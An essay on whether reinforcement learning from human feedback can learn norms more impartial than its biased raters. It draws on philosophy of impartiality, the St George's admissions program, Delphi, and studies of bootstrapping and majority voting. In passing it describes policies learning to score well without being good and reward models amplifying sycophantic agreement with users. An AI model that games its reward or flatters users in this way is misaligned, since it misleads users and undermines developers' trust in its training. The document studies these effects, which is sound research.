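# Whether Learning from Fallible Human Raters Can Yield Norms More Impartial than the Raters

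## What raters supply and what being more impartial would mean

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of the systems' outputs. Developers use it when nobody can specify in advance what makes an output good, as with the tone of a reply to a worried user or the fair answer to a question about a disputed inheritance. People compare, score or criticise outputs, and training makes the system more likely to produce what they preferred. A *rater* is anyone whose judgments are used in this process. The *learned norm* is the rule the system ends up applying to rank answers or actions.

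Raters' friends, employers, countries and opinions can influence their preferences. A system that learns its conduct from raters might therefore pick up their favouritism along with their good sense. Researchers and philosophers disagree about whether this is inevitable or whether a norm learned from partial people can be less partial than they are, partly because they have different ideas of what raters contribute and what impartiality is.

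### From comparisons to a learned norm

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard procedure in three steps. Developers first take a language model that has learned to continue text and teach it to answer questions. They then collect human comparisons of answers and use them to train a second model, the *reward model*, which rates the quality of any answer with a single number. Finally, they train the first model to produce answers that the reward model rates highly. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern, used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the final step.

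Raters do a small, repetitive task in which they see a prompt with two answers and pick one. Some interfaces also let them say how strongly they prefer it, on a scale of five or eight points, but developers commonly reduce this to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. The chosen answer only has to be better than the other, so it may still be incorrect or bad. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 95 papers and found other forms of feedback too, including scores, written comments and edits. Almost all the surveyed work on large language models relied on crowdworkers from platforms such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk. In at least 13 papers, the researchers did some of the work themselves, such as writing the principles or judging the results. Most of the comparison tasks gave raters no way to say that neither answer was acceptable.

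To turn choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model. If r(x) is the score of answer x, the probability that a rater prefers x to y is

P(x preferred to y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x) − r(y))))

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer wins about 73% of comparisons when it is one point ahead and about 88% when it is two points ahead. Training searches for the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable. Lambert points out that only differences between scores matter, because adding ten points to every answer changes no prediction. A rater's generosity therefore affects the reward model only if the rater is more generous to some people than to others.

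The formula has no term for who the rater is. When a rater picks the lower-scoring answer, the model treats the choice as a random error, which becomes less likely as the gap in scores widens. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object to this picture of people as rational but noisy. People also make systematic errors, such as weighing losses more heavily than gains or answering differently when the same choice is reworded. Many of the papers Kirk and colleagues surveyed made a related simplification by assuming that human preferences are stable and universal.

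In the final step, the model in training (the *policy*) generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy towards the answers that scored well. The algorithm tries to maximise the expected score minus a penalty, which is β times a measure of how far the policy has drifted from its starting point. Developers choose β, and a larger value keeps the policy closer to where it began. They include the penalty because the reward model only approximates what people want, and a policy with too much freedom learns to produce answers that score well without being good. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and adjust the policy directly on the pairs, though the underlying optimisation problem is the same.

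Developers also train models from written principles. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a language model compares answers using a principle from a written list. Anthropic's current document of this kind for its Claude models, *Claude’s Constitution*, "plays a crucial role in our training process". Developers still use comparisons too, and Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data among the training text. Lambert notes that nobody outside the companies knows how much of the preference data used for the latest models comes from people and how much from other models.

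### Noise and tilt

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of rater error. If errors are independent from one judgment to the next and scatter evenly around a stable preference, collecting more labels reduces their effect. If something persistently pushes judgments in one direction, more labels do not help, even when every rater works alone. This is true whatever the cause, but the paper focuses on stress. Raters who spend long periods on distressing material might start to reward different answers, and since many of them work under the same conditions, they might shift together. The paper includes a plan for testing this hypothesis, but nobody has yet measured the effect.

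Raters' own beliefs are a more familiar source of bias. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes raters who share a user's misconception and so prefer an answer that endorses it to one that corrects it. Enough of these choices can train a reward model to score agreement with the user highly for its own sake, even when the data contain users from both sides of an issue.

As a rule of thumb, Lambert describes human preference data as "high-noise and low-bias" relative to feedback from AI models, which Lambert considers more consistent and more slanted. This comparison gives no reason to suppose that raters treat all groups alike. Lambert also warns that raters have several biases, including a liking for long answers and for flattery.

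### Impartial toward whom, and in what respect

The moral philosopher Bernard Gert (2005), in *Impartiality*, argued that understanding a claim of impartiality requires knowing which group it concerns and what kind of action it covers. On Gert's definition, a person is impartial in respect R with regard to group G if and only if the person's actions in that respect do not depend at all on which members of G gain or lose. A teacher may mark the class's exams impartially and still call on boys more often than girls. Similarly, a rater may be impartial between two nationalities when checking answers for factual errors but partial when an answer is about who started a war.

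Impartiality in this sense differs from accuracy. Gert imagined a baseball umpire who resents how little people appreciate umpires and so changes the strike zone every three innings, from the widest the rules allow to the narrowest and back. This is bad umpiring and treats like cases differently, but the umpire is impartial between the teams if the umpire does not care which team this helps. Noise in a rater's judgments is the same kind of fault. A correct verdict also does not prove impartiality, since a referee who favours the home side will be right whenever the home side deserves the call.

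Impartiality also differs from neutrality, if neutrality means declining to take sides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) gives the example of a hiring committee, whose members are impartial when they choose between candidates on merit, even though they must reject someone. In another of its examples, a parent who must give an heirloom to one of two sons tosses a coin. The toss is impartial, but it is the wrong procedure if the parent had already promised the heirloom to one of them. So a more impartial norm is not necessarily a better one.

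Gert held that fully informed and impartial people can disagree, because they may rank evils such as death, pain and disability differently. If they couldn't, every split decision of the United States Supreme Court in which the justices all knew the facts and were thinking clearly would show that at least one of them was partial. For feedback, it matters more that partial raters can agree perfectly, as they do when they all discount the interests of the same outsiders.

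In *When Is Impartiality Morally Appropriate?*, Brad Hooker argues that Gert's definition is too strict. A rule that rewards workers by their productivity requires a manager to consider who benefits, yet a manager can surely apply it impartially by looking at productivity and ignoring whom they like. For Hooker, applying a rule impartially means following only the distinctions the rule makes. The objection is a good one, but we can avoid it by comparing cases in which nobody has a stronger claim, so that only the identity of the person who gains could make a difference.

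Hooker adds that someone may apply a code of rules evenly after choosing it because it suits their own group, which is easy to overlook when the judge is a machine. A system could apply the rule "benefits to foreigners count for less" without exception, and its consistency would not count in the rule's favour. Whether a learned norm is impartial therefore depends on its content as well as on how consistently the system applies it.

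### Groups A, B and C

A small example keeps these distinctions apart. Suppose a rater's score for an outcome has four parts:

score = impartial value + group bias + shared bias + noise

*Group bias* is a steady tilt that some raters have and others lack, or have in the opposite direction. *Shared bias* is a steady tilt that nearly all raters have in the same direction. There are three groups of people, A, B and C. Groups A and B supply the raters and group C supplies none. Every rater adds one point to benefits for the rater's own group, and every rater takes one point off benefits for C. The benefits under comparison are all equal in impartial value, say five points each. Leaving noise aside, the scores are these:

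| | Benefit to A | Benefit to B | Benefit to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater from A | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Rater from B | 5 | 6 | 4 |

If choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with these scores, a rater from A prefers a benefit to A over the same benefit to B about 73% of the time, and over the same benefit to C about 88% of the time. A rater from B prefers the benefit to B over the same benefit to A about 73% of the time. A developer who looked through the labels would see the two groups of raters disagree about A and B but agree in ranking C last. Combining the raters affects their opposing biases over A and B differently from their shared bias against C, and training a policy on the result can increase any bias that remains.

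The example also shows why Gert insisted on naming the group. A norm that gave five points to A, five to B and four to C would be impartial between A and B but not among all three. Gert argued that there can be no impartial method of picking the group, because impartiality presupposes a group that has already been picked. Kant confined the group to moral agents, Bentham extended it to every creature that can feel, and most people's views fall somewhere in between. C might be foreigners, infants or animals, and whether to include them is a moral decision that has to be made before bias can be measured.

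Including "impartial value" in the formula assumes that each outcome has one correct number, to which raters add their biases. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that a single number can represent even one person's values, since people may hold values that have no common scale and often construct their preferences from reasons on the spot. They propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their roles, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected negotiate and agree on these standards. Gert's disagreeing justices raise a narrower doubt, that there may be several impartial rankings and no fact that makes one of them the value in the formula. The example stipulates a correct number so that bias can be defined as deviation from it.

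A claim that a system is more impartial than its raters also needs a standard of comparison. The easiest standard to meet is the average rater. A norm meets it if the norm's tilt is smaller than the average size of the raters' tilts, ignoring their direction. A harder standard is the best rater, which matters in practice because a developer who can identify that person could rely on them instead. In the table all raters are equally partial, so the two standards coincide. Suppose instead that two raters favour their own group by a full point and a third by half a point. The average tilt is then about 0.83, so a norm with a tilt of 0.7 is more impartial than the average rater but less impartial than the best one.

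The most ambitious claim is that a norm could be more impartial than any of its raters could recognise. In the example, every rater would think a system that gave C's benefit its full five points was one point too generous. Raters would object to such a norm just as much as to one that had gone wrong, so neither their approval nor their objections could show that it was more impartial. Ideal observer theories, which identify moral judgments with the verdicts of someone fully informed and free of bias, face the same difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is little use to stipulate that the observer is very wise if we are not wise ourselves and have no idea what such a person would choose.

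Broadly, there are five positions. Some people hold that a learned norm inherits its raters' partiality. Others expect the partiality to cancel out when developers combine many raters' judgments. A third group relies on reflection, in which people or systems revise particular judgments and general principles against each other. A fourth would change the conditions under which raters judge, so that they do not know or do not care who gains. The fifth group rejects the aim, holding that certain disagreements and loyalties are legitimate and no single impartial norm should settle them. Much of the disagreement is about whether developers can tell from feedback which judgments are biased and which express a value, whether a capable learner can generalise beyond biased supervision, and whether present models are more even-handed than people.

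## The view that a learned norm inherits its raters' partiality

The simplest of the five positions is that a norm learned from partial people will be partial in the same ways. The sceptics' best argument for it is that developers fit the reward model to the raters' choices, so wherever raters are consistently wrong, training treats the right answer as an error. This argument does not assume that raters are unusually prejudiced or that machines learn badly.

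### Why training favours the biased score

Suppose, in the example of groups A, B and C, a developer recruits raters only from A. These raters choose a benefit to A over an equal benefit to B 73% of the time. An impartial reward model would predict 50%, and a partial one that scores A's benefit one point higher than B's would predict 73%.

Developers usually measure the error of such predictions by averaging −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the choice the rater made. The impartial model's average error is 0.69. The partial model's is 0.58, which is the lowest possible because the error is smallest when the predicted frequency equals the real one. So training an impartial reward model on these raters' choices will make it partial.

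More labels from A would not remove this consistent bias. Neither would a larger model, since it can fit the raters' habits at least as well as a small one. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite a mathematical analysis which found that extra parameters could increase a disparity between groups in ridge regression, a simpler statistical method.

### How optimisation enlarges a tilt

The last step of training can make matters worse. If the policy fully optimises the expected score minus the penalty for drifting from its starting point, the probability that it gives answer y is

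π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here π₀(y) is the probability of the answer before this step, r(y) is its score, β is the weight on the penalty, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. With two answers, training multiplies the odds between them by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference in their scores. If the policy starts at even odds between A's benefit and B's, and A's is one point ahead, the result depends on β as follows:

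| Penalty weight β | Odds of picking A's benefit | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 to 1 | 62% |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| 0.1 | about 22,000 to 1 | over 99.9% |

When the penalty weight is 1, the policy favours group A exactly as often as the raters did. At 2, it is more even-handed than the raters, but only because the heavy penalty keeps it close to a starting point that happened to favour neither group. At 0.1, it almost never favours group B.

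Developers can get a similar effect without this training by having a model draft several answers and keeping the one that the reward model scores highest. If half of all drafts favour A and these always outscore the others, the chosen answer favours B only when every draft does. With ten drafts, that happens about one time in a thousand.

In one sense the bias has not grown, since the gap in scores is still one point. But optimisation has removed the raters' inconsistency, which used to give B's benefit 27% of the choices. Removing inconsistency can also improve decisions, which is part of the reason models sometimes outperform their own raters. Suppose B's benefit is better than A's by one and a half points. Raters from A score it half a point ahead and choose it 62% of the time, while the policy with a weight of 0.1 chooses it over 99% of the time. If B's benefit is better by only half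 a point, the raters score A's half a point ahead. They still choose B's 38% of the time, but the policy chooses it less than 1% of the time. Optimisation therefore helps B when its benefit is better than A's by more than the raters' one-point bias, but B loses nearly all the closer cases.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proves a general version of this result, showing that training makes a behaviour more common when that behaviour goes with high reward among the answers the model would already have given. The paper also tests this prediction on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, the researchers generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. Picking the best-scoring reply from more and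 more drafts made agreement more common on those questions and rarer on the others.

Optimisation therefore amplifies any bias the reward model already has, including a bias towards the truth, which was more common in this experiment. To support their conclusion, the sceptic needs evidence that raters are biased in the wrong direction on the matter in question, and the history of automated judgment provides some.

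### A program fitted to a selection panel

In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, began writing a program to carry out the first round of the school's admissions. In that round, assessors rejected about three-quarters of applicants on their written forms alone, whereas about 70% of those who reached an interview received an offer. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, Franglen, who was also an assessor, studied how his colleagues screened the forms and wrote the program to mimic them. He mainly wanted to save time, but he also hoped to remove inconsistencies between assessors so that every applicant would face the same evaluation.

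Lowry and Macpherson (1988) described the case in a British Medical Journal editorial, *A Blot on the Profession*. Franglen kept modifying the program, and by 1979 its results had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 it was doing all the initial screening. The national application form did not ask about race, so the school inferred it from surname and place of birth. Women and applicants from racial minorities were less likely to get an interview, whatever their academic record. Lowry and Macpherson estimated that the school might have refused interviews to as many as 60 of its 2,000 applicants each year purely because of their sex or racial origin.

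Several people had a chance to stop this. A senior committee reviewed the program before the school formally adopted it and found nothing wrong. William Evans, a junior administrator, raised concerns in 1984, but a manager told Evans to keep them confidential. When staff later noticed that the program gave weight to names and birthplaces, Franglen assured them that the rules came from past admissions data and would have only marginal effects.

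The senior lecturer Joe Collier found out by chance in November 1986. In *A racist episode a necessary reminder*, Collier (2020) describes walking past an office where Evans was entering applications. Collier asked Evans to enter one applicant as male and Caucasian, and the program returned a score of 19, which meant an interview. When Evans entered the same applicant as female and non-Caucasian, the score was 37, which meant rejection. This was a simple *swap test*, which changes who stands to gain, keeps everything else fixed, and checks whether the verdict changes. The 18-point difference fits IEEE Spectrum's figures, in which a non-European name could disadvantage an applicant by 15 points and being a woman did so by three on average.

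Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that investigated racial discrimination. A minister told the UK Parliament that the Commission had published its report on 25 February 1988, and that the school accepted the allegations as proven and had revised its procedures. The school later offered places to three applicants it had rejected.

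Franglen's program was consistent in one sense. Assessors who differ will sometimes overlook a foreign name, but a program with a fixed penalty applies it every time. As Hooker warned, someone can apply a partial rule with perfect evenness. The school's administrators took the program's close match with the panel as proof that it could replace the panel, but the match was equally good evidence that Franglen had closely reproduced the panel's discrimination.

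Franglen wrote and adjusted the rules rather than training a model on labels, so the case is a precursor to learning from feedback, not an instance of it. The case also provides no evidence that the program amplified bias. Lowry and Macpherson stressed that it reflected existing bias and added none. With a correlation of 90–95%, the program could have been slightly fairer or slightly less fair than the panel. The panel was not unusually prejudiced for its time. About 12% of students at St George's had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School, and a program fitted to another school's decisions might have been worse.

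### Moral judgments from a crowd

Franglen's program imitated the assessors at one school, while Delphi, a system that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2021, imitated a crowd. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained a language model on 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations to predict how people would judge new ones. Delphi labeled killing a bear wrong, killing one to save a child acceptable, and killing one to please a child wrong. On unseen examples from the same collection, it matched the crowd's labels 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, a general language model from OpenAI.

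The researchers put a demonstration of Delphi online, and visitors soon got it to give racist and sexist verdicts. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* adds that Delphi seemed to favour the rich. It accepted spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children and objected only at $15 billion. Within days the website carried a disclaimer.

*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) measured how evenly Delphi treated different groups. The study combined 38 human rights with 213 descriptions of people to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property", and counted every disagreement as a sign of bias. Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of the statements. The rate was about 6% for descriptions of wealth or class, with poor and homeless people among the worst affected, and zero for descriptions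 of gender or sexual orientation.

Some of these disagreements may have reflected actual conditions rather than approval of them, since poor people often cannot exercise rights they have on paper. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", disagreement fell to 0.2%, which is the better measure of Delphi's norms. A few groups, including homeless people and people from North Korea, still fared worse than others.

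Most of the people who supplied the judgments were educated white Americans, so Delphi classified eating with the left hand in India or Sri Lanka as normal, though many people there find it offensive. The error looks more like ignorance than hostility, but in either case it harms people who, like group C, supply no raters.

For a later version of Delphi, called Delphi+, the researchers selected about 78,000 questions that visitors had put to the demonstration, most of them about race, gender or other identities, and asked crowdworkers to correct Delphi's answers. After also training on these corrections, the system disagreed with 0.7% of the original statements and 0.1% of the "should" versions. Crowdworkers had supplied the first judgments too, so it seems that part of Delphi's bias came from gaps in what researchers had asked, and that raters could repair it when asked the right questions.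 If the choice of questions matters this much, inheritance is less direct than the sceptic suggests.

The other version, Delphi-Hybrid, combined the crowd's judgments with ten moral rules from Gert's work, such as "do not kill". It broke a situation into parts, gathered verdicts on them from Delphi and from the rules, and searched for the overall verdict that best reconciled them. Accuracy rose by 3.7% on a set of provocative questions from the public demonstration and fell by 2.0% on the crowd's original labels. That fall illustrates a problem with using agreement with raters as the test, since a system's score would drop whether it corrected its raters or made an ordinary mistake.

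Jiang and colleagues conclude that a model built only from crowd judgments is vulnerable to prejudices that the crowd shares, and that developers should combine such judgments with principles imposed from above. They also state that Delphi is not ready to guide people's everyday moral decisions. Adding such principles conflicts with one of their reasons for learning from a crowd, which was to keep their own values out of the system as far as possible. Anyone who selects rules or corrective questions lets some of those values back in.

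### Biases that raters do not have

A learned norm can be worse than its source, contrary to what talk of inheritance suggests, because a reward model can acquire a bias that its raters lack. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied five features of answers: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user's views, and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and used a language model to write two versions of an answer that differed mainly in that feature. They then compared the choices of four reward models with the majority verdict of three people.

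The reward models preferred the exaggerated version in more than 60% of cases. Together with three commercial models used as judges, they disagreed with the human majority in about 39% of cases. Across the five features, a strong reward model fairly strongly favored responses with more of a feature (a correlation of +0.36 with winning the comparison), while people slightly disfavored them (−0.12).

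The training data suggest how this can happen. When only one of two answers contained jargon, the raters chose that answer 54.4% of the time, perhaps because answers with technical terms also tended to be more accurate. A reward model that learns to reward the jargon itself will predict well on such data but badly when someone adds jargon to an answer without improving it. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the researchers did not test what caused each model's preference.

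The effect was also uneven. Reward models' preference for lists was about as strong as people's, and their preference for flattery was no stronger than people's. But the commercial models chose the flattering version about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

None of these features concerns who gains or loses, so the study does not measure partiality between groups, but the same mechanism could produce such partiality. If answers sympathetic to group A happened to be better written, even impartial raters would choose them more often, and a reward model might learn to reward the sympathy. A sceptic could fairly say that impartial raters do not guarantee an impartial norm.

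A study of self-driving cars seems to be a purer case of raters passing on a moral bias. In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) built 200 scenarios in which a car cannot avoid a collision and must keep its course, swerve left or swerve right. They wanted a policy that minimised casualties. The policy made the casualty-minimising choice in only 42.5% of test cases when trained mainly on human comparisons, while accuracy peaked at 90.3% without the human feedback. The researchers think that raters rewarded apparent heroism, in which the car sacrifices its own occupants, and that the policy faithfully learned this preference.

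The design cannot support so strong a conclusion. There were only two raters, both from a college population, and the researchers inferred their preference for heroic self-sacrifice largely from the trained policy's behaviour. That policy never swerved left, although swerving left was correct in half of the scenarios, so a car that always swerved left would have scored 50% across the full set and beaten it. A preference for self-sacrifice does not obviously explain why a policy would swerve right but never left. A badly fitted reward model could, and the paper reports that the reward model overfitted to noise in the raters' choices. The high score without human feedback shows that the policy could learn to minimise casualties from a reward designed for that purpose, but not what the two raters valued.

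Even a much larger study with the same result would not settle whether people who prefer self-sacrifice to the lowest number of casualties are making a mistake or hold a different moral view. Feedback alone is not always enough to tell the two apart.

### Correction from outside the ratings

The sceptic is right that if training rewards only agreement with raters, and the raters all share a bias, the learned norm will share it too, and the resulting policy may apply it more consistently than they do. The St George's program comes close to meeting both conditions. But the argument does not extend to every system that learns from people, because the systems that behaved as it predicts had no source of correction beyond the ratings. Franglen tuned the St George's program to the panel's decisions, and the original Delphi learned its verdicts from crowd labels. Nobody rewarded either system for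 giving the same verdict when only the person's identity changed.

Developers can add such a reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* derives the smallest change to a reward model that stops training from making an unwanted behaviour more common. In the example with raters from A only, the change subtracts one point from every benefit to A, which returns the policy to even odds. This requires a reliable way to detect which answers favour A and a decision that favouring A is a fault, and the raters' choices provide neither. The subtraction also only restores the starting point, so it would preserve any partiality the model learned in earlier training.

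Bharadwaj and colleagues tried a cruder correction, adding training pairs in which the answer with an exaggerated feature was always rejected. The reward models' disagreement with people fell from about 39% to 33% on average, but it rose for lists and flattery, which the models had not favoured too much before. Correcting for a bias that does not exist creates a new one, so developers need to know which biases their raters and models have before they intervene.

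At St George's, that knowledge came from changing an applicant's recorded sex and race and seeing how the score changed. The program's fixed weights also gave the Commission firmer evidence than it could easily have obtained about a panel's private reasoning. The Race Relations Act provided a standard that did not depend on how the panel had marked earlier applicants.

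## The view that combining many raters removes their partiality

Franglen's program at St George's reproduced the selection panel's discrimination, but a program that copies people's judgments can still outperform them by being more consistent. Groups also often judge better than most of their members. These findings support the view that developers can remove raters' partiality by combining many judgments. However, both depend on errors that vary from one judgment or person to the next and so tend to cancel out. Combining judgments therefore removes partiality only to the extent that raters differ in whom they favour.

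### Judges and models of judges

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, reanalysed a study in which 29 clinical psychologists used personality-test results to rate 861 psychiatric patients on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. Hospitals and clinics had already diagnosed each patient as psychotic or neurotic, but the psychologists did not know the diagnoses.

Goldberg then built a model of each psychologist, using linear regression to find the weights for the 11 test scores that best reproduced the psychologist's ratings of the patients. Goldberg did not use the diagnoses in this step, so the models learned only from the psychologists' judgments. Goldberg measured the accuracy of ratings by their correlation with the diagnoses, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

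| Source of the ratings | Correlation with diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Typical model of a psychologist | 0.31 |
| Average of all 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
| Model of that average | 0.33 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Most accurate model | 0.43 |
| Best linear formula, fitted to the diagnoses | 0.46 |

The model was more accurate than the psychologist in 86% of cases. Even when Goldberg fitted the models to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were more accurate in 72% of the comparisons. Averaging the psychologists' judgments improved accuracy more than modelling them did, and a model of the averaged judgments was slightly less accurate than the average itself.

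The most accurate psychologist still did better than the average of all 29. Goldberg found no dependable way to identify the best judge without knowing the diagnoses, which is a problem for a developer who might prefer to use only the best rater. The psychologists whose judgments a formula could predict most closely were no more accurate than the others, and agreement with the group was not a reliable sign of the best judge.

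### What consistency removes

Goldberg used an equation to show when a model will outperform the person it copies:

model's advantage = G·Re·(1 − Rs) − C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

Re is the accuracy of the best linear formula, 0.46 in this study. G is the correlation between the predictions of the judge's model and those of the best formula, so it measures how close the judge's weights are to the best ones. Rs is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the ratings the judge's model predicts. It falls below 1 when the judge departs from that model, through tiredness or through insight that a linear formula cannot express. C measures that insight as the correlation between the model's errors in predicting the ratings and the best formula's errors in predicting the diagnoses.

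The first half of the equation is what the model gains by always following the formula, and the second half is the insight it loses. For the typical psychologist, the gain was 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.23, or about 0.07, and the loss was 0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64, or about 0.05. For the averaged judgments of all 29, the loss was slightly larger than the gain, because averaging had already removed much of the inconsistency that modelling removes.

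A consistent prejudice is part of the judge's formula, so it lowers G and the model reproduces it. Suppose a judge rates job applicants whose later performance depends entirely on skill. The judge gives skill a weight of 1 and membership of a favoured group a weight of 0.5. If both variables are standardised and uncorrelated among the applicants, G is 0.89. If the judge also applies the formula inconsistently, with an Rs of 0.8, and the departures from it are unrelated to performance, the judge's ratings correlate with performance at 0.72 and the model's at 0.89.

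The model predicts much better than the judge but is exactly as prejudiced. Group membership accounts for 13% of the variation in the judge's ratings and 20% of the variation in the model's, because the model leaves out the judge's random error. Modelling therefore looks like an improvement on the judge by accuracy alone, but a change for the worse by the treatment of the two groups alone.

In this example, a developer could remove the prejudice by leaving group membership out of the formula. This fails when other information can indicate group membership, as surnames and birthplaces did at St George's. It also conflicts with standard advice for making such models accurate. Armstrong (2001), in *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, recommends including every variable the expert might be using, and notes that interviewers may respond to a candidate's looks or accent without realising it. Including these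 variables also has the benefit that the model can reveal the prejudice.

Averaging many judges can reduce the prejudices that differ between them, but not those they share. Goldberg's figures allow a rough test of how far the psychologists shared errors in weighting the test scores. Averaging the 29 psychologists raised G only from 0.68 to 0.72. If their weighting errors had been independent, it would have risen to about 0.98, so they must have shared most of those errors. Goldberg quotes an earlier textbook by Cronbach and Gleser, which warns that a model built from several judges will still weight information badly if the judges share misconceptions.

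Armstrong describes a case from 1917 in which experts rated 500 ears of corn to predict the size of the crop. The experts largely agreed with one another, and a model of a typical expert matched their ratings closely. But the model's predictions correlated only weakly with the actual yield, because the experts gave too much weight to the length of the ear.

### How general the advantage is

Models of judges have done well in many other fields. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compared results from five studies, including Goldberg's. In all five, the models were more accurate on average than the judges. Camerer (1981), in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, concluded that replacing judges with models of themselves improves judgments slightly under almost any realistic conditions.

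More recently, Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, combined 35 studies and found that models were more accurate than the people they modeled on 42 of 52 tasks. The average gain in correlation was 0.07, with 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts. The figure for novices may be the better guide, because most raters of language models are crowdworkers. But the tasks were predictions and estimates, such as whether a firm would go bankrupt or how fast someone would run a marathon. Researchers could check those answers, which they usually cannot do for moral judgments.

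Dawes and a colleague, Bernard Corrigan, also built formulas with random weights, ensuring only that each piece of information counted in the right direction. On average, these did about as well as the models of judges, and formulas that weighted everything equally did better in all five studies. Judges knew which information to use and in which direction it should count, but their sense of how much each piece mattered added little.

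This finding suggests a way to reduce partiality. A developer could ask raters which considerations matter and then set the weights by some other method. This would remove any favouritism in the raters' weights, but not in their choice of considerations. If raters count a foreign surname against an applicant, a formula with equal weights could give the surname more influence than they did.

Consistency can also make the results worse. In the 11 studies Armstrong reviewed, the model was more accurate than the judges in eight, about as accurate in two and less accurate in one. In that one, 116 interviewers assessed 26,197 conscripts to the Israeli military. The interviewers gave credit for independence, which had no obvious bearing on the study's measure of success, disciplinary offences. Models of the interviewers did slightly worse than the interviewers themselves, with a correlation of 0.216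 compared with 0.230. Armstrong also cites evidence that academic reviewers are biased against surprising new findings, and suggests that researchers with such findings should hope the reviewers are unreliable. Members of group B have the same reason to hope for unreliable raters when all the raters come from group A.

### Majority votes

The best-known argument for relying on numbers is a theorem that the French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a group votes between two options, one of which is correct. If each voter has the same probability p of being right, p is more than one half, and the voters' errors are independent, then the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and this likelihood approaches certainty. For an odd number of voters n, the probability that the majority is right is

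P = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n, and the sum runs over every k greater than n/2. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives essentially the same formula for a technique in which a language model answers a question many times and a program picks the most common answer.

| Number of raters | Majority right if each is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each is right 40% of the time |
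|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

The right-hand column follows from the same mathematics. A majority magnifies whatever tendency its members have, so if each of 101 raters is wrong more often than right, their majority verdict will be wrong even more often. This can easily happen when group C's interests are at stake. Suppose raters from A compare a benefit to B with a benefit to C that is better by half a point. Because they take one point off the benefit to C, each of them chooses correctly only 38% of the time, and a majority of 101 does so less than 1% of the time. The same raters could be excellent judges of questions where the groups' interests don't conflict.

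Raters can work alone and still not be independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that votes are correlated whenever something influences several voters at once, such as shared evidence, a shared language or a hot room. One voter's mistake then makes it more likely that something misleading has affected the others too. A prejudice that raters absorbed from the same culture correlates their judgments in the same way.

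Suppose 70% of questions are straightforward, and each rater gets these right 75% of the time. The other 30% are misleading, and each rater gets them right only 25% of the time. Overall, each rater is right 60% of the time, as in the middle column of the table. But the majority of 101 raters will be right on nearly all the straightforward questions and wrong on nearly all the misleading ones. It will therefore be right about 70% of the time instead of 98%, and adding another thousand raters would not help.

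Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call voter independence "notoriously violated" and prove a more modest theorem, in which large groups are fallible but still better than small ones. The example fits this description, since 70% is better than 60%. Pooling is worth doing even when errors are correlated, provided raters are right more often than not on most kinds of question. But it cannot protect people whose interests are at stake mainly in the other kinds.

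### Estimating which raters are reliable

A simple majority vote counts every rater equally, although some are more reliable than others. Developers with an answer key could check each rater against it. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating raters' reliability without an answer key, and many later methods for combining crowdworkers' labels build on it.

The method first treats the majority's answer to each question as provisionally correct. It estimates each rater's error rates against these answers, then re-estimates the answers, giving more weight to the raters who appear more reliable. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stabilize.

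When there are two possible answers and raters are equally reliable whichever one is true, a rater with accuracy a receives a weight of log(a / (1 − a)). A rater who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.2, and one who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.4, so one 90% rater can outvote five 60% raters. A rater who is right only 10% of the time has a weight of −2.2, so the method counts that person's votes in reverse. It can therefore correct a consistent error as well as a random one, as long as only a few raters make it.

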